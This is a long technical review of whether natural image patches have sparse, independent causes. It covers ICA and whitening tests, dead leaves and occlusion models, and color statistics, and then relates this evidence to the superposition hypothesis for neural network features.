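Their second test was the average log-loss, roughly the number of bits per dimension a model needs to encode patches it was not fitted to, so lower is better. For this test they added a spherically symmetric model of the whitened patches. It assigns a probability to the length of the whitened vector and treats all directions as equally likely, so it contains no filters. It has only two parameters.

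| Model | Gray patches (bits per dimension) | Color patches (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Principal components | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| Independent component analysis | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| Spherically symmetric model | 1.65 | 1.67 |

On gray patches, the spherical model improves on random whitening by more than three times as much as ICA does. This counts against the claim that sparse, independent causes generate image patches, because the better model includes no causes other than a vector length.

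Lyu and Simoncelli explain why ICA can improve so little on whitening. If the whitened data are spherically symmetric, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, so no choice of directions can reduce the remaining dependence. The Gaussian is the only spherically symmetric distribution whose components are independent. When they tested blocks from eight woodland photographs, ICA was again barely better than principal components, while their length-adjusting transformation did much better on most of the images.

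Eichhorn and colleagues permuted the values of each ICA output across patches, separately for each output. This kept every histogram intact but destroyed any dependence among the outputs. They then converted the shuffled data to random directions. If the ICA outputs had been independent, shuffling would not have changed the distributions along these directions. Instead, the distributions changed from Laplacian to very close to Gaussian, so the outputs were dependent.

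If the sources were independent, a random filter would have a kurtosis of about 3.3, well below the measured 5.9. A 7 by 7 gray patch has 48 dimensions after subtracting its mean brightness, and a random direction in 48 dimensions keeps on average 3/(48 + 2), or 6%, of the excess kurtosis of independent sources. The ICA outputs have a kurtosis of 7.8, which is 4.8 above the Gaussian value of 3, and 6% of 4.8 is about 0.3.

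These tests use codes with as many outputs as dimensions, so they don't test overcomplete sparse coding, in which using one atom to explain a patch reduces the need for others. They also average scores over all patches, and a model can get the best average by matching the distribution of contrasts without capturing edges. Images sampled from the spherical model, for example, would have no outlines.

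A small percentage of the redundancy may still be important. As Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge, most of the redundancy in a photograph comes from neighboring pixels being alike, and the rest may carry much of what people recognize. They reply that patches drawn from the ICA model look no more natural than those drawn from the random-whitening model. They also compressed the patches with each code and found that principal components needed up to one bit per dimension less than ICA for the same squared error. I find the sample comparison more relevant, since squared error over pixels is a poor guide to what matters in a picture.

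### Replies from the sparse coding side

Proponents of sparse coding accept that the coefficients are dependent. Olshausen presents an independent prior in a talk that also has a slide titled "Statistical dependencies among coefficients." The usual response is to keep x = Ds and replace the prior. In a 2006 paper, Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan list models that do this by adding a higher level of hidden variables, which coordinate the variances of the simple-cell-like filters below.

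Fitting such a model requires deciding which coefficients share a scale. Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan call this the assignment problem in *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, and they propose a probabilistic version of the Gaussian scale mixture to solve it. Coefficients that share a scale are likely to lie along contours. Schwartz and Simoncelli found that neighboring filters with the same orientation depend on each other more than perpendicular ones, and they attribute this to object edges that run smoothly from one filter's position to the next.

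Changing the prior keeps the equation but gives up the assumption that the coefficients are independent, and with it the idea that each one represents a separate cause. If a group of whitened coefficients shares a scale and is otherwise Gaussian, activity within the group is no longer sparse either, because all the coefficients are active together in high-contrast parts of the image. Their joint distribution is then spherically symmetric, so rotating the atoms within the group gives an equally good model, and the statistics no longer favor one set of patterns over another.

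Whitened patches from real images are not spherically distributed. A spherical distribution would have the same tails in every direction, but ICA found directions with a kurtosis of 7.8, compared with 5.9 for random directions. This difference is much smaller than independent causes would produce.

Wainwright and Simoncelli say that their hidden scales, z, correspond to "local image structure", and in Schwartz and Simoncelli's example both filters respond strongly at a high-contrast edge. A large z may mean only that the image has some structure at that location. A photograph could then have few causes in the sense that only a few places contain structure, even though each of those places makes many coefficients large at once. I think this is the best interpretation of the joint statistics, and it is quite different from the claim that a few independent patterns add up to make a given patch.

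A more direct reply is to count the coefficients needed to rebuild an image, rather than look at filter outputs. Perrinet (2016), in *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images*, did this for 600 images of 256 by 256 pixels, using a dictionary of edges at 24 orientations and 8 scales in every position. His algorithm repeatedly picks the edge that best matches the image and subtracts it. On average, 2,048 edges captured more than 95% of the energy. That is about 0.01% of the 16.7 million coefficients available, and about 3% of the number of pixels.

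This result is decent evidence for sparse coefficients. But with around 256 atoms per pixel, a greedy search will find a close match to almost any local pattern, so the result should be compared with the result for noise whose contrast varies in the same way. The amplitudes within each image followed a log-normal distribution, whose width varied considerably between images, from sparse scenes to dense textures. Pooling statistics across images that differ in this way can also produce heavy tails.

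### Color without patches

*Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) avoids many of these problems by studying a space small enough to inspect directly. It ignores the arrangement of pixels and treats each one as a point in three dimensions, with coordinates given by the pixel's simulated effect on the eye's long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones. The study pooled 503 calibrated images from five public datasets, over 225 million pixels in all, then removed correlations and scaled each axis to the same variance.

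The excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, was −0.6 for the axis that is roughly brightness, 4.3 for the axis that compares short-wavelength cones with the other two types, and 27.0 for the axis that compares long- and medium-wavelength cones. A Gaussian source that was switched on a tenth of the time would also have an excess kurtosis of 27.

The tails also depend on direction within the plane of the two color axes. They are heavy at 0 and 260 degrees and roughly Gaussian or lighter at 135 degrees, and they differ between opposite directions. Most pixels are close to gray, but saturated colors of particular hues occur more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution.

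One shared scale can't produce this pattern, because it would give every direction the same kurtosis and treat each direction like its opposite. Belsten and colleagues also argue that the pattern isn't an artifact of processing. Their rescaling and histogram equalization should if anything reduce kurtosis, the heavy-tailed directions don't line up with the three cone types, and the pattern holds across cameras and investigators. They suggest that the tails come from saturated objects such as foliage, fruit and sky, because surface color tends to be uniform within an object while brightness changes with shading. That would be a physical cause, but they leave it to future work to test whether the tails are linked to what is in the images.

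Pooling pixels from hundreds of scenes could also produce this asymmetry. A few unusually red pictures among many dull ones would stretch the distribution toward red, just as varying contrast stretches it in both directions. The asymmetry rules out mixtures of Gaussians centered on the same point, but not differences in average color between scenes.

They then fitted a sparse coding model with nonnegative coefficients, trying dictionaries of four to eight atoms. Four is the minimum needed to reach every point in three dimensions without negative coefficients. With four atoms, two pointed toward red and yellow-green, and the other two toward black and white with a tilt to blue. With five, a separate atom represented blue. With six, the atoms lined up with red, green, blue, yellow, black and white, the colors that observers traditionally describe as unmixed. The match is striking, though it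 appears at one particular dictionary size.

The black and white atoms lie along the brightness axis, where the distribution has lighter tails than a Gaussian. The model needs them to reconstruct brightness, so an atom from a sparse fit can point in a direction without a heavy tail.

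## Whether learned image components match surfaces and edges in the world

Researchers can measure what produces a photograph without fitting a model to it. They can measure how much light surfaces reflect, how far away the surfaces are and what light falls on them, and they can trace outlines by hand. These measurements test the strictest version of the claim that images have sparse causes, in which a cause is an object, surface or light in the world. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) treats the claim as settled by the physics of image formation, from which "we know a priori that image representations are sparse".

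### Measuring the causes directly

The light that a matte surface sends to a camera is the light falling on it multiplied by its reflectance, the fraction it reflects. In 2007 Attewell and Baddeley published a survey of reflectances in several environments, using sampling methods from biology. Their later paper, *The Relationship Between Language and the Environment*, reports that the best-fitting curves were beta distributions, which cover only values between 0 and 1. The means below are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated from the fitted curves.

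| Environment | Mean reflectance | Most common reflectance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern interior | 33% | 18% | 2.3 |
| Urban exterior | 11% | 3.5% | 4.8 |
| Deciduous woodland | 8% | 4% | 4.9 |

Indoors, reflectance has lighter tails than a Gaussian. Outdoors, its kurtosis is above 3, but only because the distribution is skewed, with many dark surfaces and a few bright ones. None of the three distributions peaks at zero, unlike the prior for a sparse coefficient. A surface as dark as charcoal, which reflects about 4% of the light, is still present in the scene.

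A laser scanner produces a range image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a brightness. The distances are not sparse, since every pixel whose beam hits a surface has one. But distance changes slowly along the ground or a tree trunk and jumps where the trunk ends and the background begins, so the differences between neighboring pixels are heavy-tailed.

Researchers measure illumination by photographing the light arriving at one point from all directions. The spatial statistics of these pictures resemble those of ordinary photographs. The sun or a lamp is far brighter than everything else in them, but a surface receives light from many sources, because walls, ground and foliage also reflect light onto it.

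Geisler and co-workers outlined by hand the objects in many pictures of foliage. They then calculated how much more likely two short edges at a given distance and angle were to belong to the same outline than to different ones. These ratios predicted well whether people would judge two edges to be part of the same contour. Because one outline produces many edges, real edges are far from independent.

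So the quantities themselves are mostly not sparse. Their changes from place to place are, because surfaces extend over many pixels and end abruptly.

### The dead leaves model

The dead leaves model builds images from opaque surfaces that overlap. Matheron introduced it in 1968 to study materials, and its name comes from the overlapping leaves on a forest floor. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, applied a version of it to photographs. They scatter flat opaque shapes at random positions and depths, and sample each one's size and brightness independently. They place the shapes from front to back until no gaps remain, and each pixel takes the brightness of the nearest shape that covers it.

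The sizes have to follow a particular law if the images are to look statistically the same at every magnification, as photographs roughly do. Let f(r) be the distribution of sizes r. Changing the scale by a factor σ changes both coordinates of every position and also every size, which gives three factors of σ. The collection of shapes stays the same only if

f(r) = σ³ f(σr)

and the solution is f(r) proportional to 1/r³. Halving the size then makes shapes four times as common, so each range of sizes from r to 2r has the same total area. The law needs cut-offs at both ends. If there is no smallest size, microscopic shapes cover the whole image, and if there is no largest size, a single shape almost always fills it.

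Pitkow, in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, found a way to calculate the model's statistics exactly. For two pixels, the calculation starts with the topmost shape. If it misses both pixels, it can be ignored, because what lies beneath is another dead leaves image with the same statistics. Only the first shape to cover at least one of the pixels matters, so

P(same shape) = Q(both) / (Q(both) + Q(exactly one))

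where each Q is the probability that a randomly placed shape covers those pixels. If a shape has an 8% chance of covering both pixels and a 2% chance of covering exactly one, the two pixels show the same shape 80% of the time. Repeating the argument layer by layer handles more pixels, but the number of ways to divide pixels among shapes grows so fast that exact results stop at about a dozen.

Suppose each shape has a uniform brightness drawn from a Gaussian. The difference between the two pixels is exactly zero 80% of the time and Gaussian otherwise, so its kurtosis is 3/0.2 = 15. This heavy tail comes entirely from the shapes being larger than the gap between the pixels, since the brightnesses themselves are Gaussian and nothing in the scene switches on and off.

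### What the model reproduces

Lee and colleagues compared dead leaves images with two large databases of photographs. They found good agreement on how filter outputs behave across scales and on the joint distributions of two pixels and of paired outputs from Haar wavelets, which are filters that subtract one block of pixels from its neighbor. Contrast variation alone would give the Haar pairs elliptical contours of equal probability. In photographs the contours are diamonds and other angular shapes, and dead leaves images produce these shapes too, even when every leaf is a circle.

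Pitkow's calculations explain where these shapes come from. When an object's boundary lines up with one filter, that filter's output is large and the output of a perpendicular filter at the same place is small. As the boundary turns, the first output falls by as much as the second rises, so the pairs of outputs trace out a diamond. The bow tie, in which one output spreads out as another grows, also comes from object boundaries. A large output usually means that a boundary runs through the filter. Because boundaries are long, the same one probably runs through a nearby filter too, and that filter's output may be positive or negative.

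In the simplest version of the model, the histogram of differences between neighboring pixels has a narrow peak on top of a broad bump, while the histogram from photographs is close to a Laplacian. Pitkow attributes the mismatch to treating each pixel as a single point. A real pixel collects light over a small area that may contain many small objects. Replacing each point with a 16 by 16 grid of samples gave the histogram the nearly exponential tails of real images.

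The model also defines when two edges share a cause. Pitkow first counted a pair as sharing a cause if any object appeared at both edges. By this definition, the edges of two separate objects in front of the same wall share a cause, because the wall appears at both. The calculation therefore favored a shared cause for every arrangement of the two edges, which contradicts Geisler's data. When Pitkow required the shared object to be the nearest one at both edges, the results closely resembled the pattern from the hand-drawn outlines.

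These results support the idea that objects are the causes of images, because a simple model of independent opaque shapes with a suitable range of sizes explains many statistics together. But they do not show that the shapes must be opaque. In *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012) describe a heated debate over whether occlusion is responsible for the power spectrum of natural images, and Lee and colleagues note that models with transparent objects can also be fully scale-invariant. Pitkow adds that although nothing on the Moon's surface hides anything else, pictures of it look like dead leaves images, because new craters erase old ones and small craters are more common than large ones. The statistics favor a world in which a single cause determines each point.

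The dead leaves model also fails to reproduce one property of photographs, which become roughly Gaussian when normalized by local contrast. Pitkow concludes that object boundaries can't be the source of this property, so variations in texture or lighting probably contribute.

### Patches as flat regions and edges

In *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, Zoran and Weiss found that a mixture of 200 Gaussians described patches of photographs better than sparse additive models did. They tested the models on patches of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels, scoring each model by the probability it gave to patches it had not seen. The mixture generates a patch by picking one of the Gaussians and drawing the whole patch from it. It scored higher than independent component analysis and a sparse coding model with twice as many atoms as dimensions, and it removed noise better than either. The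 sparse coding model scored slightly lower than the version without the extra atoms.

A mixture of only two Gaussians beat independent component analysis. The first eight to ten Gaussians differ mainly in contrast. In larger mixtures, some specialize in textures and others in boundaries, where most of the variation lies on one side of a line through the patch.

Zoran and Weiss then defined a small dead leaves model in which each patch is randomly chosen to be flat or to contain an edge. A flat patch has a single texture with its own contrast and average brightness. An edge patch is divided by a straight line at a random angle and position, with a different such texture on each side. Given the line and the contrasts, the patch is Gaussian, so the whole model is a Gaussian mixture. The main patterns of its edge patches closely resembled those of the boundary Gaussians learned from photographs.

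A patch in this model has only one or two surfaces, so it has very few causes. But its code as a sum of patterns is not sparse, because once the model has picked a Gaussian, it adds up all of that Gaussian's patterns, each in a random amount.

### When one surface covers another

Whether an atom corresponds to a cause in the scene depends on how causes combine to form the image. If a surface of brightness 40 covers one of brightness 10, the pixel has brightness 40, but the model x = Ds adds the two and gives 50. Suppose that in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with a black background, a horizontal strip of brightness 40 crosses in front of a vertical strip of brightness 10. With one atom for each strip, the additive model is correct everywhere except the center pixel. Correcting that pixel requires another component of −10, which matches nothing in the scene.

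Without that corrective component, the least-squares fit gives the strips brightnesses of 37.5 and 7.5, with an error of 2.5 at every pixel on the arms and 5 at every pixel in the center. If the vertical strip is in front, the center has brightness 10 and the correction has to be −40. The additive model can avoid negative corrections by treating the hidden strip as two short pieces on either side of the crossing, but it then represents one strip as two components.

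The sign of an edge atom's coefficient shows which side of the edge is brighter, but not which side is in front. Pitkow needed to know which side was in front to tell which edges belong together.

### Building occlusion into the sparse model

Lücke and co-workers developed a rule in which each pixel takes the maximum of the atoms' contributions instead of their sum. Where a strip of brightness 40 crosses one of brightness 10, the rule always gives 40, even when the darker strip is in front and the correct value is 10. A model of true depth order would have to consider every ordering of the components, and the number of orderings grows too quickly for practical fitting.

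Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, isolated the effect of this change by fitting two models that differed only in whether the atoms combine by adding or by taking the value of largest magnitude. In both models, each atom was either present or absent, and they estimated the number of active atoms and the noise as part of the fit. Before fitting, they filtered the patches to imitate the processing between the eye and the cortex.

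Both models produced many striped atoms like those of Olshausen and Field. The maximum model used four to five atoms per patch on average, while the additive model used seven to eight. The maximum model also produced many more "globular" atoms, which are round with a surround of opposite sign. Two crossing striped atoms can add up to a roughly round spot, so an additive model has little need for a separate round atom. Taking the maximum of the same two atoms doesn't produce a spot. In the example patches, the round atoms tended to represent corners and the ends of branches.

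Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice also show large proportions of globular cells, which Bornschein and colleagues take as evidence that the visual cortex allows for occlusion. Two earlier additive models had produced many globular atoms, but their designers had set the level of sparseness by hand. The match with neurons is stronger evidence about what brains do than about what is in a photograph.

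The maximum model was worse at reproducing the patches. On four examples, its relative error ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the additive model with the same on-or-off atoms. Standard sparse coding, in which coefficients vary continuously, had errors of 0.08 to 0.12, but it used many more atoms, which matched the visible edges least well. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the parts of a scene.

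A test with known causes is more informative. Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues (2015), in *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding*, drew hundreds of overlapping strokes of random brightness, width and position, with later strokes covering earlier ones. They cut the picture into 61,009 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each containing up to five strokes, and added noise. They then fitted dictionaries of 100 atoms to the patches, using either a model that combines atoms by taking their maximum or standard additive sparse coding.

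The maximum model learned atoms that each showed a single stroke, and the number it used rose almost in line with the number of strokes in the patch. The additive model did not learn stroke-like atoms at any of the three sparseness settings. At the least sparse setting, it used nearly 80 atoms for every patch, however many strokes the patch contained. Its average squared error was 1.81, far below the noise variance of 625, so it was reproducing the noise along with the strokes.

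On a photograph of forest undergrowth, the maximum model had an average squared error of 76. The additive model's error was 270 when it was about as sparse as the maximum model, and 0.93 when it used about 75 of its 100 atoms.

This comparison also changes the prior, though. The maximum model's prior allows a coefficient to be exactly zero or to take a range of nonzero values. When Shelton and colleagues kept the maximum but narrowed that range, the model still found strokes. They did not test an additive model with the new prior, which would have separated the effects of the two changes. Bornschein and colleagues did hold the prior fixed, but they used photographs, whose true components are unknown.

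### Few causes and the right causes

The claim that an image patch has few causes is separate from the claim that additive atoms recover them. The evidence that a patch has few causes is reasonably good when the patch is small compared with the objects in it. Pitkow shows that when the pixels lie within a distance u of one another and the smallest object has size r, the chance of finding k objects among them falls roughly as (u/r)^(k−1). If u is a tenth of r, an edge between two objects appears in roughly one patch in ten, and a junction of three in about one in a hundred. In a lawn or a thicket, the smallest objects are no bigger than the patch, so this argument gives no reason to expect few causes.

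The number of active atoms in a patch can differ from the number of objects in it. Bornschein and colleagues' maximum model uses several line segments to describe a single branch, so its four or five atoms per patch might correspond to one or two objects.

The evidence that additive atoms recover the causes is much weaker. The strips show that a sum cannot represent overlapping surfaces without corrections, and Shelton and colleagues' additive models missed the strokes in the one experiment where the right answer was known. A better test on photographs would check whether an atom is active at boundaries that people have outlined by hand, as in Geisler's pictures, and inactive elsewhere. Bornschein and colleagues instead compared atoms with the visible parts of example patches.

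## What the superposition hypothesis claims

The sparse model of images assumes that each patch has only a few causes. The superposition hypothesis makes a similar assumption about neural networks, that only a few features are active at once, and claims that a layer can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions.

### Overlap and recovery

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, wrote the two-part definition that Shi and colleagues adopt. Let f be the list of n feature values for one input, and let W be a table with m rows and one column for each feature. The activation is

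h = Wf

This is x = Ds without the noise. The letters differ because W and f belong to the network, while D and s are what a researcher fits. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. The direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other.
2. A single decoder, which can be any function from the m activations back to the feature values, recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

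The tolerance ε is fixed in advance. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance, so it is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's mean.

The second condition excludes some cases that look like superposition. Suppose two independent, equally common features, each either 0 or 1, have the same direction in a one-dimensional layer, so that h = f₁ + f₂. When h is 1, the activation doesn't show which feature is on, and the best possible decoder has an R² of 0.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser criterion that would include this case. It requires only that the matrix WᵀW not be invertible, which is true whenever features outnumber dimensions.

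Neither of Prieto and colleagues' conditions involves the number of dimensions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap, and a linear decoder recovers both features exactly, so two features in two dimensions can be in superposition. The hypothesis adds that there are more than m features, where m is the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure this with a "packing degree", the largest number of features that one decoder can recover, divided by m. The hypothesis requires a packing degree above 1, and its value depends on ε and on which decoders are allowed.

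### Polysemantic neurons and linear representation

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition was proposed partly to explain such neurons, but they can have other causes. For example, two features might lie along the axes of a plane, so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the features have values f₁ and f₂, the first neuron now receives 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second receives 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so both are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the two directions remain perpendicular and rotating them back restores the original code.

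Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-workers on networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and training can leave them there. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. Feature directions can also overlap in a transformer's residual stream, which has no preferred axes, so it makes little sense to ask what one of its coordinates responds to.

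The linear representation hypothesis is a separate claim that each feature adds its own fixed direction to the activation, in proportion to the feature's value. A layer with 768 dimensions and 100 features on perpendicular directions would satisfy it without superposition. If a layer satisfies it with more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and the feature values may or may not be recoverable.

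These ideas are older than their current name. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) cite earlier examples, including Goh's work of 2016 and a 2020 paper by Olah and co-workers. They also cite a 2018 study of word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words, in which the vector for "tie" was a sum of several components. The largest components lay close to words for clothing and words for competition records. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers had speculated about superposition, but they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network, so they built their toy models.

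### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze n numbers into m dimensions and then reconstruct them. The input f is artificial. Each of its entries stands for a feature, which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wf, then f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset for each output. Training minimizes the average over inputs of

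L = I₁(f₁ − f′₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f′₂)² + … + Iₙ(fₙ − f′ₙ)²

Each Iᵢ is the importance of a feature, which is the weight on that feature's error in the loss. The experiments varied the sparsity S and the importances.

With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data were.

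The ReLU removes some of the errors caused by overlap between feature directions. When only feature i is active, the output for another feature j, which should be zero, is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ fᵢ + bⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two directions. In a linear network, any overlap between them produces an error. With a ReLU, a negative overlap produces a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero, so there is no error. A negative offset bⱼ can cancel a small positive overlap, although it also shrinks the outputs of active features. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs where several overlapping features are active together, and sparsity makes these inputs rare.

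Elhage and colleagues then studied two features in one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition with the first, or gave it the whole dimension, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

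### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work this case out by hand. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and store both in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

The ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05, out of 10,000 inputs about 9,025 have neither feature active, 950 have exactly one, and 25 have both. The decoder is right about the first two groups. In the third group the features cancel, h is 0, and the decoder reports that both are absent. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p² = 0.0025, and the variance of each is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so

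R² = 1 − 0.0025/0.0475 = 0.947

The best linear decoder estimates f₁ as 0.05 + h/2. It gives 0.55 when only f₁ is active and −0.45 when only f₂ is. Its R² is 0.5 at every value of p, because the other feature contributes half of the variance of h. So a researcher testing this layer with a linear probe, a linear decoder trained to read off one property, could wrongly conclude that the layer barely represents either feature.

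The ReLU decoder's total error over both features is 2p² = 0.005. A network that stores only f₁ and always outputs 0 for f₂ has an error of p = 0.05, ten times as much. Outputting the average of f₂ instead would lower the error only to 0.0475.

A little more arithmetic reproduces the three outcomes of the experiment. If the first feature has an importance of 1 and the second an importance of v, dropping the second feature gives a loss of vp, dropping the first gives a loss of p, and sharing the dimension gives a loss of (1 + v)p². Sharing has the lowest loss when v lies between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. That range runs from 0.053 to 19 at p = 0.05 and from 0.43 to 2.3 at p = 0.3, and it vanishes at p = 0.5. As the second feature becomes more important, it is first dropped, then shares the dimension, then has the dimension to itself, and the range in which it shares is wider for sparser features.

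### How many features fit

When n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the Welch bound limits how far apart they can be. The largest overlap between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, and directions 120 degrees apart achieve it. For 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions the bound is 0.031, but the interference from many active features adds up. With 64 active features of strength 1 and overlaps of random sign, the interference on any one feature would typically be about 8 × 0.031 = 0.25. If all the overlaps had the same sign, it would be about 2, twice the size of the signal. Interference therefore depends more on the number of features active at once than on the total number of features.

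Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colors. They assign red, green and blue to three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point because equal amounts of all three colors cancel out, so no decoder can distinguish them. If at most two of the three colors can be present, every point corresponds to exactly one color, although this rules out salmon and white.

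Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a sufficient width for a layer. If at most k of the n features are active and their directions are suitably chosen, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover all the feature values exactly. Among all the feature values that would produce the activation, the decoder picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. A Laplacian prior gives the same rule for noiseless image codes.

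The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, rather than running an optimization like this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within ε, whichever k features are active. They prove that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. Doubling the number of active features requires about twice the width with the optimizing decoder but nearly four times the width with a linear one. With either decoder, n can grow exponentially with the width if k stays fixed.

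The sufficient width comes from choosing random directions, with m large enough that no two overlap by more than ε/k. The interference from k active features is then at most ε. The necessary width is harder to prove, because the vector used to read a feature doesn't have to be the direction that stores it. In the plane, for example, features stored along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) can be read without interference by the vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Garg and colleagues show that feature directions can even be strongly correlated, as long as each is nearly perpendicular to the vectors that read the other features. Overlap between directions is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the features interfere.

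| Decoder | Which patterns of k active features | Width needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of absolute values | Every pattern | k log(n/k) |
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | Every pattern | Nearly k² |
| One linear map, an offset and a ReLU, random directions (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Every pattern | k² log n |
| One linear map, an offset and a ReLU, well-spread directions (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Almost all random patterns | k log n |

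The last two rows cover the simpler task of deciding which features are active when each is either 0 or 1. They suggest that much of the width a simple decoder requires is needed to handle the worst possible combination of features, so a network in which that combination is rare may need far less.

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) tested whether training finds such arrangements. It trained the toy model at different widths with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with sizable directions and one with almost none, even though all the features had the same statistics. The network always stored more features than it had dimensions, and above a critical width it stored all 10,000. This width is about what compressed sensing would suggest. It grows roughly as k log(n/k), where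 k is now the average number of active features.

### Why the features have to be heavy-tailed

The clearest account of when sharing pays comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of n features, with each weight serving as that feature's importance, but it has fewer than n dimensions to do so. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Writing κ for their kurtosis and vᵢ for their importances, the average squared error is

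(κ − 1) × Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 × Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from giving features the wrong strength, which includes dropping them, and the second is the loss from overlap. Higher kurtosis increases the loss from dropping features but not the loss from overlap, so it favors sharing.

Suppose two features of importance 1 must be stored in one dimension. Storing one and dropping the other gives a loss of κ − 1. If they share the dimension, the loss is lowest when both directions have squared length (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and it is then 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing therefore gives a lower loss exactly when κ + 1 > 4, so the threshold is a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian.

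Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same kurtosis threshold holds for any number of features. At or below it, the best network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and drops the others. Above it, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. If λ is the importance above which a feature gets its own dimension and κ is the kurtosis, features with importance between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share. The lower limit of this range is two thirds of λ at a kurtosis of 4 and about 6% of λ at a kurtosis of 36.

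A feature that is zero except with probability p, and otherwise uniform between two opposite values, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p). This is 36 at p = 0.05 and stays above the threshold of 3 for any p below 0.6, so a feature doesn't have to be rare for sharing to occur in this model. A Laplacian feature would also exceed the threshold, so the looser sense of sparseness from the work on images is enough. The exact threshold applies only to squared features and squared error, though networks with other activation functions showed a similar pattern.

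Vision scientists measured kurtosis in photographs, whereas in these toy models the experimenter chooses it. Elhage and colleagues assume that the features in their artificial data are sparse, outnumber the neurons and vary in importance. To support the sparsity assumption, they note, for example, that most positions in an image have no horizontal edge and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and they cite Olshausen's work on natural images. The hypothesis for networks therefore depends partly on the older assumption about images. Because the toy models assume sparsity, they show what a network does when its features are sparse, but they don't show that the features of real networks are sparse.

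The toy models also assume that features are independent or nearly so. Without that assumption, superposition can arise in another way. If one feature is always the average of two others, two dimensions can hold all three exactly, however often they are active. Prieto and colleagues studied a realistic version of this. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding words such as prepositions, and recorded with ones and zeros which words occurred in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. Then they trained an autoencoder like the one in the toy model to compress these lists.

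The network gave similar directions to words that tend to occur together, so "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". Interference between correlated features can therefore be useful. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, a shape that other researchers had already found in language models. Correlated features shared similar directions most often in networks with a very narrow layer or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Overlapping directions in a trained network may therefore reflect correlations between features rather than the packing in of unrelated sparse features.

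### Expansion and compression

The cortical model of images and the superposition hypothesis use the same equation in opposite directions. The cortical model encodes a signal in more units than the signal has effective dimensions, with few of those units active. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer encodes many features, few of them active, in a smaller number of units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the feature values from the layer's activations.

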